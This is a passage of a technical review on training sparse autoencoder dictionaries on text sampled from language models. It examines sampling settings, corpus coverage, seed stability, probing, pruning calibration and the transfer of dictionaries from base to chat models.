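Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated three million conversations, or 1.28 billion tokens, in about 52 hours on four A100 GPUs. This would cost about $360 at the estimated cloud price of $0.12 per thousand conversations.

Xu and colleagues designed Magpie to produce training data for other chat models, and no published dictionary appears to use it. The nearest parallel is *Training Domain Draft Models for Speculative Decoding* (2025), which used Magpie text to train a small model to guess a larger model's next tokens. The paper lists freedom from data-selection bias as an advantage, but Magpie replaces the researcher's biases with the model's own. Over half of the requests Llama-3-70B-Instruct generated sought information, and Xu and colleagues attribute the weak reasoning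 of models trained on Magpie data to its small share of reasoning tasks. Magpie also works on models whose chat training left user turns out of the loss, so that training never directly taught them to write as real users do.

System prompts can correct some of the imbalance. *SmolLM2* (2025) used them to produce a balanced set of a million three-turn conversations. But in Xu and colleagues' comparison, adding a generic system prompt generally made the requests easier and lower in quality.

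### Temperature and truncation

Temperature controls how strongly the sampler favours likely tokens. At temperature $T$, a token with probability $p_i$ gets the new probability

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

At $T = 1$ nothing changes. Suppose that the model has two options, with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01. At $T = 0.7$, the second falls to

$$\frac{0.01^{1/0.7}}{0.99^{1/0.7} + 0.01^{1/0.7}} \approx \frac{0.00139}{0.98574 + 0.00139} \approx 0.0014.$$

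It has become about seven times rarer, which is close to the tenfold drop in the earlier example where a feature lost its latent. A passage that depends on three such choices becomes about 360 times rarer.

Truncation removes unlikely options altogether. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. If the model has two options for the next token, with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, top-p sampling at 0.95 keeps only the first, so the second never occurs there, however much text the model generates. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it removes every alternative at every step.

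To sample from $p_{\text{model}}$ itself, a researcher therefore needs temperature 1 and no truncation. People usually avoid these settings because models tend to give ill-formed text too much probability, so more of it gets sampled. For a dictionary meant to cover a pretraining corpus, some garbled text is probably a smaller problem than a missing tail. Chat rollouts may call for different settings. If the deployed model runs at temperature 0.7, rollouts at 0.7 resemble its replies more closely than rollouts at 1 do.

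Xu and colleagues sampled the user turns in Magpie at temperatures from 1 to 1.25 and top-p values from 0.99 to 1. In a comparison of nine combinations, higher values slightly lowered the rated quality of the requests but made them much more diverse. Diversity here means the average distance from each request to its nearest neighbour in an embedding space, which could also rise if some requests became incoherent. *Every Sample Matters* (2025), which describes a code model trained partly on Magpie text, also recommends high values for generating user turns.

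Xu and colleagues generated the replies greedily, reasoning that the most probable word is more likely to come from the model's training data. Greedy decoding may suit a dataset for training chat models, but a corpus for fitting a dictionary would then include only one of the model's possible replies to each prompt.

### Narrow, repeated and memorised text

Even at temperature 1, a chat model's replies can be less varied than the text it learned from. A standard idealisation of reinforcement learning from preferences shows why. If $\pi_0$ is the model before this training, $r(x,y)$ the reward for reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$, the best policy satisfies

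$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If two replies start out equally likely and one gets a reward 1 point higher, then with $\beta = 0.25$ it ends up about 55 times as likely as the other. A higher sampling temperature narrows this gap but also raises the probability of replies that are uncommon in real text.

Base models avoid this problem, but their samples aren't a full substitute for real text. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trained Pythia-160M on its own text for five rounds, after which the model's loss on real text was 0.75 nats higher than that of a copy trained on real text. A corpus sampled once from the original model should have milder defects, since errors build up over the rounds.

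Repetition distorts how often features appear. If a model gets stuck repeating a sentence for 400 tokens, the features in that sentence are counted many times, as are any features involved in copying earlier text. Counting repeated word sequences within each sample catches most loops. Across samples, *Breaking the Block* removed dialogues that shared sequences of 20 tokens or words, while *SmolLM2* used embeddings to remove conversations with similar meanings. Removing texts with similar meanings is riskier for a dictionary because it reduces real differences in how common subjects are.

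Models can also reproduce passages from their training data. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work that extracted such passages from GPT-2 and ChatGPT. A memorised passage puts real text into a corpus meant to be model-written, and if it also appears in the evaluation text, it makes transfer look easier than it is. Searching for long exact matches between the sampled corpus and the evaluation text reveals this overlap. A corpus meant for publication needs a separate check for private information.

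### Length and document boundaries

Unconditional samples start at the beginning of a document, so a corpus of samples cut off at 512 tokens contains many titles and opening paragraphs but few conclusions or bibliographies from long documents. Cho and colleagues fitted their dictionaries on sequences of 128 tokens for GPT-2, 512 for Pythia and Llama, and 1,024 for Gemma. None of these sequences is long enough to include features that appear only after several thousand tokens of context.

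Self-written conversations can also be too uniform. The three million from Llama-3-8B-Instruct average 426 tokens per turn, with a standard deviation of 217. In WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and OpenAI's chatbots, the average is 727 and the standard deviation 819.

Joining short samples into longer blocks saves computation, but the model then processes each sample after unrelated text that wasn't there when it generated the sample. *Breaking the Block* compared joined and separate samples on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a limit of 2,048 tokens for both. Keeping the dialogues separate cut the reconstruction error by about 35% and reduced the change in the model's predictions to about a third of its size with joined samples. The evaluation also used individual dialogues, so part of the advantage may come from matching the evaluation format.

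Average scores are a poor guide to whether a corpus has enough tokens. In one test on Qwen3-8B, Ghosh and colleagues recovered 98.4% of the loss with a dictionary fitted on 5 million tokens and 98.9% with one fitted on 500 million. Dictionaries with such similar reconstruction can still have very different latents, as with Gemma-2-2B earlier.

### What the FaithfulSAE corpora cover

Cho and colleagues checked what share of each model's vocabulary appeared anywhere in its corpus and what share appeared as the first token of a sample. They also compared the first tokens with the model's own predictions, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

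$$D = \sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

where $P(v)$ is the model's probability of starting with token $v$ and $Q(v)$ is the share of samples that do. A perfect match gives zero.

| Model | Tokens (millions) | Vocabulary used anywhere | Vocabulary used as first token | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 111 | 99.8% | 21.5% | 0.26 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 100 | 99.3% | 5.4% | 1.05 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 103 | 99.0% | 3.1% | 1.12 |
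| Pythia 6.9B | 58 | 99.4% | 13.4% | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2B | 121 | 93.4% | 0.4% | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 110 | 95.8% | 8.3% | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 110 | 96.1% | 9.2% | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 180 | 98.0% | 10.3% | 0.11 |

First-token coverage is low partly because each sample has only one first token. If every sample had the full length used in fitting, the GPT-2 corpus would contain about 865,000 samples and the Gemma corpus about 118,000. Gemma's vocabulary is also five times as large as GPT-2's, and many tokens are word fragments that would rarely start a document. These factors do not explain all the variation in coverage. The Pythia 6.9B corpus covers four times as many first tokens as the 2.8B corpus, even though it has about half as many tokens and the same vocabulary.

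The divergence helps show which openings the model favours, but its exact values need caution. Language models give every token some probability, so the formula gives infinity if any token never comes first. The reported values are finite, so they must depend on how the calculation treats missing tokens.

Cho and colleagues suggest that the narrow range of openings may explain why their dictionaries were less stable across seeds than dictionaries fitted on web text. They propose raising the temperature or drawing the first token from a uniform distribution. A uniform distribution would start as many documents with each obscure word fragment as with "The", so it would add variety but also many openings that the model almost never produces. Generating more samples would broaden the range without overrepresenting rare openings.

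### Tokens are not concepts

A token counts as covered if it occurs at least once. For a token with frequency $f$, the chance of this among $N$ tokens is about $1 - e^{-fN}$, if occurrences are independent. In a sampled corpus of 100 million tokens, a token that occurs once per 20 million has a 99% chance of being covered, with only five expected occurrences. If the same token occurs once per million in real text, a real corpus of the same length would have about 100 occurrences, a twentyfold difference that vocabulary coverage barely reflects.

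Many concepts also have no token of their own. A veiled threat or a proof by contradiction can consist entirely of common words, so a corpus could contain every token in the vocabulary but neither of these.

It is more useful to list the concepts the dictionary needs to capture and count how often each appears in the sampled text, using keywords where possible and a classifier otherwise. For a dictionary with a million alive latents, the threshold from Claude 3 Sonnet gives a rough target of about 100 occurrences in a corpus of 100 million tokens. If a concept never appears among $N$ independently sampled tokens, its frequency is below $3/N$ with 95% confidence.

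A sampled corpus can contain very little about an important subject. In the Magpie data, a safety classifier put only 0.002% of the conversations from Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the category of suicide and self-harm, which would be about 60 out of three million. If these conversations were of average length, they would supply about 20 of every million tokens. By the same rough threshold, that is too few for a dictionary with 16,384 alive latents to have one for the subject. A dictionary with a million might have a latent for the general subject, but 60 conversations offer little material for learning finer distinctions.

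Lists miss concepts that nobody thought to include. If some real text is available, a researcher can embed the real and sampled texts and measure the distance from each real text to its nearest sampled text. Distances between separate sets of real texts provide a baseline. Real texts that are unusually far from any sampled text suggest gaps in the sample. Xu and colleagues made a related comparison by plotting 10,000 requests from each of four datasets on a two-dimensional map. Magpie covered the areas of the other three, but those datasets were also synthetic, so the map gives no evidence that Magpie covers what real users ask.

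The most direct check uses a dictionary already fitted on real text for the same model. The researcher runs the model on the real and sampled text and compares how often each latent is active. If a latent is common on real text but almost absent on sampled text, a dictionary fitted on the sampled text would probably miss that feature. The check can only detect missing features that the existing dictionary contains.

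### Gemma Scope 2

The largest published use of rollouts for dictionaries is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, it provides SAEs and transcoders for every layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 at five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

For the base models, McDougall and colleagues used text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining data. Google developed the models, so it did not need a substitute for that data. For each chat model, they fine-tuned the matching base model's dictionary on conversations. The user prompts came from OpenAssistant, a crowdsourced collection, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains a million real conversations with chatbots. The corresponding Gemma models generated the responses.

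McDougall and colleagues chose this approach because earlier work at DeepMind had found that most latents carry over from a base model to its chat version. It also speeds up training and makes the two dictionaries easier to compare. It probably broadens coverage too. Latents that are inactive on the rollouts receive little or no direct update during fine-tuning, so those for subjects that never came up should largely survive from the pretraining text. A dictionary fitted from scratch on the same rollouts would lack them. Because the fine-tuned dictionaries started from ones trained on pretraining text, Gemma Scope 2 cannot show how well model-sampled text works alone.

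Other large releases used different approaches. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven Qwen models, only one of which is a chat model. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fits SAEs to Qwen3 chat models, but on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages.

McDougall and colleagues evaluated Gemma Scope 2 on text from Gemma 3's pretraining distribution unless they state otherwise. They measured L0, FVU and loss increase on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The main exception is their comparison of circuits in the 1B chat model, which used one short prompt about a fictional "National Data Authority". They did not compare a chat dictionary's performance on Gemma's own replies with its performance on real conversations that Gemma did not write, or compare that dictionary with one fine-tuned on real conversations instead of rollouts.

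Pretraining text is also a poor test of how well a dictionary handles the chat template. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, *Breaking the Block* found that an SAE fitted on public pretraining text had about 13 times as much squared error on special tokens as one fitted on dialogues, with both corpora cut into blocks in the same way. A chat dictionary could therefore do well on documents and still fail on the special tokens that separate a user's words from the model's.

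## What dictionaries fitted on model-sampled text have been shown to do

The most direct evidence comes from *FaithfulSAE*, the source of the eight sampled corpora in the coverage table above. Cho and colleagues presented it in July 2025 at the student research workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They suspected that web text contains material the model never learned to handle, so an SAE fitted on it might learn latents that reflect the text rather than the model, and training with different seeds might produce different latents. If so, fitting on the model's own text should give more reproducible dictionaries with fewer spurious latents.

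To test this, Cho and colleagues fitted TopK SAEs with 12,288 to 18,432 latents, each at a single layer about two-thirds to three-quarters of the way through the model. They fitted each SAE on 100 million tokens (150 million for Llama 3.1 8B) and used two random seeds per combination of model and text. For GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and three Llama models, they compared sampled text with FineWeb and with the Pile, a public mixture of web pages, books, papers and code. For Pythia 1.4B and 2.8B, they also made comparisons with three collections of instructions. All of these are base models, so the results don't cover text sampled from chat models.

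### Reconstruction on other corpora

One of the experiments is a transfer test in the sense used here. Cho and colleagues took dictionaries fitted separately on sampled text, the Pile and FineWeb, and tested each on all three sources, as well as on OpenWebText (an open imitation of GPT-2's training data) and TinyStories (simple stories written by other language models). They measured loss increase, squared error and explained variance for each pairing, on five models.

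The dictionaries fitted on sampled text reportedly did about as well as those fitted on the Pile, which supports the weakest of the three claims about transfer, that reconstruction carries over to real text. The FineWeb dictionaries had a considerably higher loss increase and generalised less well overall, which suggests that the choice between two real corpora can matter more for reconstruction than the choice between the Pile and the model's own samples. A plausible reason is that FineWeb consists of filtered web pages, while the Pile and an unconditional sample also include other kinds of document, such as code.

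The support is limited because each result comes from a single dictionary (the one with seed 42), so we can't tell how much the scores would vary between runs. Cho and colleagues also emphasise that the sampled-text dictionaries performed more consistently across the five collections than the FineWeb ones, but a more consistent dictionary can still perform worse. For example, a dictionary that increases loss by 0.3 on every corpus is more consistent than one that increases it by 0.1 on its own corpus and 0.25 elsewhere, but it is worse on all of them. The most useful comparison is between the dictionary fitted on sampled text and one fitted on a real corpus, with both tested on that corpus.

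Even a tie there would not show that the two dictionaries share latents, as the experiments by Ghosh and colleagues made clear.

### Agreement between seeds

Cho and colleagues measured reproducibility by pairing the latents of two dictionaries that differed only in their seed. They counted a pair as shared if the decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to match, so the two sets of percentages are not comparable. Cho and colleagues' results for Pythia were as follows.

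| Text used for fitting | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own samples | 71.5% | 29.1% |
| Samples from the other Pythia model | 68.9% | 22.9% |
| Alpaca (instructions) | 71.4% | 22.3% |
| Open-Instruct (instructions) | 71.3% | 22.1% |
| FLAN (instructions) | 61.1% | 12.8% |

On the 2.8B model, the model's own text clearly leads the instruction sets, by 7 to 16 points. On the 1.4B model, it leads Alpaca and Open-Instruct by only 10 and 16 latents out of 14,336. The instruction sets also differ from the model's own text in kind, not just in author. FLAN, for example, fits many academic datasets into a limited number of templates, and that repetition could lower agreement no matter who wrote the text.

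The second row is more informative about authorship because both Pythia corpora are unconditional samples of about 100 million tokens. Each model's dictionaries agreed better when the text came from that model. A richer corpus should have helped both models, so this pattern is the paper's best evidence that the author of the text matters. However, each percentage comes from only one pair of dictionaries.

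In the same row, samples from Pythia 2.8B gave less agreement on Pythia 1.4B than Alpaca or Open-Instruct did. This is hard to reconcile with Cho and colleagues' explanation that agreement falls as text moves further from what the model learned. Both Pythia models learned from the Pile, so text from one should be more familiar to the other than a set of instructions is.

Against web text, sampled text did slightly worse.

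| Model | Sampled text | The Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 52.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.2% | 57.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 38.8% | 38.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 10.7% | 9.4% |

Cho and colleagues write that agreement was lower with sampled text than with web text on all models, but on GPT-2 it was slightly higher with sampled text than with FineWeb. On average, agreement with sampled text was about two points lower than with either web corpus. They conclude that web text is diverse enough to cover what the model can do, and that the additional material in it does not make the dictionaries less stable. This differs substantially from the original hypothesis, which predicted that it would.

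Later work does not always reflect that the claim was weakened. Gerasimov and colleagues cite *FaithfulSAE* as reporting that model-generated text improves stability across seeds. Model-generated text did give more stable dictionaries than instruction data, at least on Pythia 2.8B, but the comparison with web text favored web text.

The very low figures for the larger Llama models may be due more to unfinished training than to the text. Cho and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0002 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, 0.0001 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.00006 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only 50% more tokens for the 8B model. In Lim and colleagues' experiments on Pythia-70M, the share of stable latents was still rising steeply beyond 50 million tokens. Nine in ten latents fail to reappear on any corpus, so the difference between 9.1% and 9.4% is not worth interpreting.

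In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues masked random sets of stable latents and sets of unstable latents four times as large, to compensate for the unstable ones being active less often. Masking the unstable latents changed explained variance only slightly, while masking the stable ones lowered it much more. This would explain why the sampled-text dictionaries could be a little less reproducible than those fitted on the Pile but reconstruct activations about equally well.

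Agreement between seeds measures precision. Dictionaries fitted on a narrow corpus could be nearly identical across seeds and still lack many of the features that occur in real text.

### Probing

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations. Cho and colleagues passed labelled texts through each model, replaced the activations with a dictionary's reconstructions, averaged these over all the tokens of a text, and trained a logistic regression on the result. The tasks were to judge the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), the grammatical acceptability of sentences (CoLA) and the sentiment of Yelp reviews. (They describe a fourth task, classifying news by topic, but report scores for only these three.)

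Sampled text came first in 12 of the 18 cases across six models. If the three corpora were equally good, each would come first in about six, so the count looks impressive, but the accuracies look less so.

| Task (average of six models) | Sampled text | The Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 81.4% | 82.0% | 82.7% |
| CoLA | 72.0% | 71.1% | 70.2% |
| Yelp | 89.6% | 89.3% | 89.7% |
| All 18 cases | 81.0% | 80.8% | 80.9% |

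Several of the wins for sampled text are tiny, such as 68.89% against 68.88% for the Pile on CoLA with Llama 3.2 3B. The largest loss, 6.7 points behind FineWeb on SST-2 with Gemma 2 2B, is much bigger than most of the wins. The 18 cases are also not independent, because the three tasks reuse the same dictionaries.

Dictionaries fitted on sampled text scored highest in all six CoLA cases, which Cho and colleagues single out as the most consistent result for sampled text. But roughly 70% of the sentences in CoLA are acceptable, so a classifier that always answered "acceptable" would score about as well as many of these probes. The biggest CoLA margin, 6.1 points over FineWeb on Pythia 2.8B, is mainly due to the FineWeb dictionary's score of 63.7%, which is lower than that classifier's.

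Other experiments suggest that probing gaps would be weak evidence about latents even if they were larger. Korznikov and colleagues fixed an SAE's decoder directions at random values and trained only its other parameters. For one SAE type, explained variance fell from 81% to 27%, but the accuracy of probes that used a single latent fell only from 76.6% to 70.9%. Ghosh and colleagues found that single-latent probes gave broadly similar results for dictionaries fitted on 5 million and on 500 million tokens, and sometimes did better with 5 million.

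The probes in *FaithfulSAE* are less sensitive still, because they use whole reconstructions. Gupte and colleagues explain the problem with a linear autoencoder, a simplified SAE without sparsity. Suppose that the columns of $W$ are $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1, so that the reconstruction of $x$ is $WW^\top x$. If a second autoencoder uses the rotated directions $WQ$, where $Q$ is a rotation matrix, then

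$$(WQ)(WQ)^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top .$$

Both autoencoders give exactly the same reconstructions, so a probe on those reconstructions scores the same for both. But a property that one unit captures in the first autoencoder may be spread over many units in the second.

Sparsity restricts such rotations in a real SAE but doesn't rule out the same effect. Gupte and colleagues trained Pythia-160M repeatedly on its own text and adapted its SAE to the changed model, after which reconstruction largely recovered. Probes that used all the latents did about as well as in a control trained on real text, but probes limited to the best one, two or five latents did worse. Gupte and colleagues found no such lasting effect on Gemma-2-2B. Because they changed the model, while Cho and colleagues changed only the dictionary's text, their results don't establish whether fitting a dictionary on sampled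 text has this drawback. The results do show that the *FaithfulSAE* probes could have missed it.

### Fake features

Cho and colleagues call a latent a "fake feature" if it is active on more than 10% of tokens in randomly generated sequences. They reason that random tokens contain nothing meaningful, so a latent that is often active on them probably doesn't represent anything. Using a million random tokens, they report the percentage of latents that are fake features, such as 0.42% for Llama 3.1 8B. Multiplying each percentage by the dictionary's size gives the number of fake features, averaged over seeds.

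| Model | Latents in dictionary | Fake, sampled text | Fake, the Pile | Fake, FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12,288 | 14.0 | 14.5 | 19.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14,336 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18,432 | 35.0 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16,384 | 68.0 | 87.5 | 90.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18,432 | 100.0 | 104.5 | 110.5 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 14,336 | 55.5 | 55.5 | 54.5 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 15,360 | 71.5 | 68.5 | 67.0 |

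Sampled text gave the fewest such latents on five of the seven models, and on the two larger Llama models the reduction is 15 to 22 latents per dictionary. These differences look more systematic than the probing results, but they concern well under 1% of each dictionary, so most latents are unaffected by whatever the measure captures.

What it captures is doubtful. A TopK encoder keeps the $k$ largest entries on every token, however meaningless the token is. For Llama 3.1 8B, $k$ is 80, so on random text the average latent in each of the three dictionaries is active on about

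$$\frac{80}{16{,}384} \approx 0.5\%$$

of tokens, regardless of the text used for fitting. A dictionary with fewer latents above the 10% line is therefore just as active on nonsense as the others. Its activity is only spread over more latents. If every latent were active on exactly 0.5% of random tokens, the dictionary would have no fake features at all.

The threshold also flags latents that are active on a large share of any text. Gao and colleagues examined the densest latents of many SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, the layer that Cho and colleagues used. The two densest were always the same. One was active on about 40% of tokens and grew stronger later in the text, and the other was active on about 35% and was stronger near the beginning. Random tokens also have positions, so both latents would probably count as fake even though they track position, a real property of text.

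Researchers disagree about how many dense latents are like this. Gao and colleagues also found pairs of dense latents pointing in nearly opposite directions, and conjectured that optimisation had failed, leaving one latent to cancel unwanted activity in the other. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that such pairs reconstruct particular directions in the model's activations. When they removed the space spanned by the dense latents and fitted new SAEs, few new dense latents appeared, which suggests that dense latents come from the model rather than the training procedure. They identified dense latents that track position, parts of speech and the model's uncertainty about the next token, among other things.

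If Sun and colleagues are right, a lower count could even mean that a dictionary describes some of these real signals less well. The latents that Heimersheim worries about would mostly go undetected. For example, a latent for Wikipedia's citation syntax is spurious in his sense if the model has no dedicated direction for that syntax, but it would rarely be active on random tokens. A better check would compare how often each flagged latent is active on random tokens and on ordinary text. A latent active on 40% of both is dense, while one active on 40% of random tokens and 0.1% of real ones is suspect. Cho and colleagues' results don't distinguish these two cases.

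### Pythia and its own corpus

For most of these models, neither web corpus is the text the model learned from, so a good result for sampled text could mean only that the web text was a poor stand-in. Pythia is different, because its developers trained it on the Pile and published the data. (Cho and colleagues used a version of the Pile without the copyrighted parts, so the match is close but not exact.)

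The advantages of sampled text disappear on the Pythia models. The numbers of fake features are equal on the 1.4B model, at 55.5, and are 71.5 against 68.5 on the 2.8B model. Averaged over the three probing tasks, sampled text is ahead of the Pile by 0.7 points on the smaller model and behind by 0.5 on the larger. Cho and colleagues attribute the fake-feature result to the overlap between Pythia's pretraining data and the two web corpora.

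This is roughly what one would expect if a base model's samples are a good substitute for its pretraining corpus, or if the measures hardly respond to the text. FineWeb, which Pythia was not trained on, gave the fewest fake features of the three on both models. On Pythia, agreement between seeds differed more than any other measure, but Cho and colleagues do not report it for dictionaries fitted on the Pile, so it is missing from the comparison in which "sampled" and "real" are most clearly defined.

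### The missing comparison between latents

Cho and colleagues compared dictionaries fitted on the same text with different seeds. They did not match latents between dictionaries fitted on sampled text and dictionaries fitted on web text, so their experiments provide no direct evidence for the second claim about transfer, that both texts yield the same latents. They also did not examine what individual latents respond to, which is needed to test the third claim. They acknowledge that the interpretability of individual latents is untested and propose case studies. No later work appears to have done these studies or repeated the experiment.

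Part of the comparison needs no new training, because three of the Llama 3.1 8B dictionaries can be downloaded from seonglae's page *SAEs for use with the SAELens library* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Two were fitted on sampled text, with seeds 42 and 49, and one on FineWeb, with seed 42. Matching the two sampled-text dictionaries to each other measures the effect of changing the seed alone, which gives a baseline for matching the seed-49 dictionary to the FineWeb one.

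This model has the lowest baseline. When only the seed changes, just 9.1% of the latents (about 1,500 of 16,384) reappear, which leaves little room for a further drop. A test on GPT-2, where more than half reappear, would give a much clearer result.

### Self-generated text in model compression

Researchers who compress language models had the same idea earlier and tested it with more repetitions. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, and pruning removes some of the weights. Most methods use the model's activations on a small calibration set to decide which errors are harmless. The calibration text usually comes from C4, a public web corpus that, like FineWeb, stands in for the model's training data.

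Williams, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2024), in *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning*, replaced the calibration data with text that the model generated from its beginning-of-sequence token at temperature 1. Each calibration set had 128 examples of 2,048 tokens. They drew five sets from every source, tried two quantization and two pruning methods on five models, and tested the compressed models on standard language tasks. The table gives average accuracy after SparseGPT, one of the pruning methods, removed half of the weights.

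| Model | Before pruning | C4 | Own samples | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 60.7% | 49.7% | 50.8% | 43.4% |
| Phi-2 | 65.8% | 54.3% | 56.4% | 50.1% |
| OPT 6.7B | 57.4% | 52.8% | 52.7% | 47.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 67.4% | 57.3% | 56.8% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8% | 54.8% | 53.8% | 47.3% |

Calibrating on random tokens loses four to eight points compared with C4, so the choice of text matters. Each model's own samples recover most of that loss, and on two models they exceed C4. The largest gain is on Phi-2, which was trained on a substantial amount of text written by GPT-3.5. C4 is an especially poor substitute for that kind of training data, so the result fits the argument that sampling helps most when public text differs from the training data. With quantization, which is less sensitive to calibration data, the differences between sources are mostly small.

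The samples from Llama 3.1 8B also contained a smaller share of distinct word sequences and used less of the vocabulary than C4 or Wikipedia text. For the three models with multilingual training data, Williams and colleagues had to restrict the first token to common English words to get mostly English text. That restriction suits English benchmarks, but in a corpus for a dictionary it would remove much of the text from which latents for other languages could form.

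Pruning can succeed with text that would be inadequate for a dictionary, because it uses much less information. Wanda, the other pruning method they tested, scores the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ as

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\|X_j\|_2,$$

where $X_j$ lists the values of input $j$ on all calibration tokens, and removes the weights with the lowest scores. The text affects the result only through one number per input. Suppose that an input has size 1 on each of the 262,144 tokens in a calibration set, so that the norm is 512. If a rare feature raises it to 10 on a single token, the norm becomes about 512.1, a change of 0.02%. Wanda would almost certainly remove the same weights with or without that token. SparseGPT also takes account of how inputs vary together, but it too works with totals over the whole set.

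These results therefore suggest that a model's own text produces activations with about the right overall size and correlations. This is relevant to reconstruction, which depends heavily on those statistics. The results don't show whether a dictionary would contain latents for rare features, because a feature that occurs once per million tokens has only about a one-in-four chance of appearing in a calibration set of this size.

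Later work on reasoning models gives a better idea of why self-generated text helps. In *Think Before You Prune*, Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2025) pruned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers. They compared three kinds of calibration data: pretraining text, mathematics problems with the datasets' solutions, and the same problems with the model's own responses. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the pruned model scored 35.1% with the self-generated responses, 24.4% with the datasets' solutions, and about 26.6% with the best pretraining corpus.

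The problems were identical, so the topic cannot explain the gap of almost 11 points. But the supplied solutions are short, while the model's responses contain long passages of exploratory reasoning. When Xiang and colleagues removed this reasoning and kept only the model's own final write-up, the advantage over the supplied solutions vanished. Responses with a wrong final answer did nearly as well as correct ones, averaging 40.6% against 41.3% on three benchmarks. In this case, calibration benefited from a kind of text that public datasets lacked, and there is little sign that it also helped that the model wrote the text.

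## Separating the effect of the text from the effect of the model

Researchers often fit a dictionary on a base model's web-text activations and then apply it to a chat model. This changes both the text, from web pages to conversations, and the model, whose weights have been altered by further training. A crossed design separates the two effects by changing only the text and then only the model.

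Write $F(m,t)$ for a dictionary's FVU on the activations of model $m$ on text $t$. For a base model $B$, its chat version $C$, web text $w$ and conversations $c$, the total change is

$$F(C,c) - F(B,w) = \big[F(B,c) - F(B,w)\big] + \big[F(C,c) - F(B,c)\big].$$

The left bracket is the effect of the text, measured on the base model, and the right bracket is the effect of the model, measured on conversations. Changing the model before the text gives a different split. If $F(B,w)=0.20$, $F(B,c)=0.25$, $F(C,w)=0.22$ and $F(C,c)=0.30$, the model effect is 0.05 on conversations but 0.02 on web text. A single figure for the effect of the model would therefore be misleading.

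The dictionary was also trained on a particular model and a particular kind of text. With two models and two kinds of text, there are four ways to fit a dictionary and four ways to test each one, so a complete design would have 16 combinations. Each experiment below covers only some of them.

### One text, two models

In July 2024, Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski and colleagues kept the text fixed and varied the model. They fitted SAEs on the Pile at a middle layer of the base and chat versions of three models, then tested each SAE on both versions of its model. The SAEs for Mistral 7B had about 131,000 latents.

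| SAE fitted on | Tested on | L0 | Loss increase | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 95 | 0.12 | 68.1% |
| Chat model | Base model | 72 | 0.28 | 52.6% |
| Chat model | Chat model | 101 | 0.08 | 69.2% |
| Base model | Chat model | 126 | 0.10 | 60.9% |

On the chat model, the base SAE raised the loss by 0.10 nats, compared with 0.08 for the chat model's own SAE. The base SAE's explained variance was eight points lower, even though it used a quarter more latents per token. Most of the additional error therefore seems to lie in directions that matter little for predicting the Pile. Transfer was worse in the other direction, with the chat SAE raising the base model's loss by 0.28 nats, more than twice as much as the base SAE did.

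Loss increase is a less reliable guide on Qwen 1.5 0.5B. The base SAE explained much less of the chat model's variance than the chat SAE did (59% against 76%), but raised the loss by less (0.24 against 0.43). Chat training had made this model worse at predicting the Pile, with a loss of 2.99 against 2.29 for the base model. The base SAE's reconstructions may partly undo that change when they replace the true activations. This is only a guess, but it is consistent with another result, that base reconstructions lowered the chat model's loss on users' prompts, which chat training doesn't teach it to predict.

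These figures exclude activations with unusually large norms. On Mistral, these came from about 0.2% of tokens, mainly newlines and the beginning-of-sequence token, and SAEs from the other version of the model reconstructed them very badly. Including these tokens lowered the base SAE's explained variance on Mistral's chat model from 60.9% to 32.2%. Squared error magnifies such failures. If one activation in 500 were 50 times as long as the rest and the SAE missed it entirely, its squared error would be five times the total squared length of the other 499.

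For Gemma v1 2B, the base SAE failed on the chat model even without them. It raised the chat model's loss by 6.99 nats, compared with 0.06 for the chat SAE, and its squared error was about 16 times the variance of the activations. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to an unusually large difference between the weights of the base and chat models.

For Mistral, training the base SAE further on the chat model's activations improved its fit to the chat model. This took 5 million tokens, less than 1% of the 800 million used to fit an SAE from scratch. With the outliers included, explained variance rose to 65.4%, close to the 69.4% of the chat model's own SAE, and the loss increase fell from 0.14 to 0.11. The additional training used the Pile again, so it adapted the SAE to the new model but not to new text. The method was not tried on Gemma.

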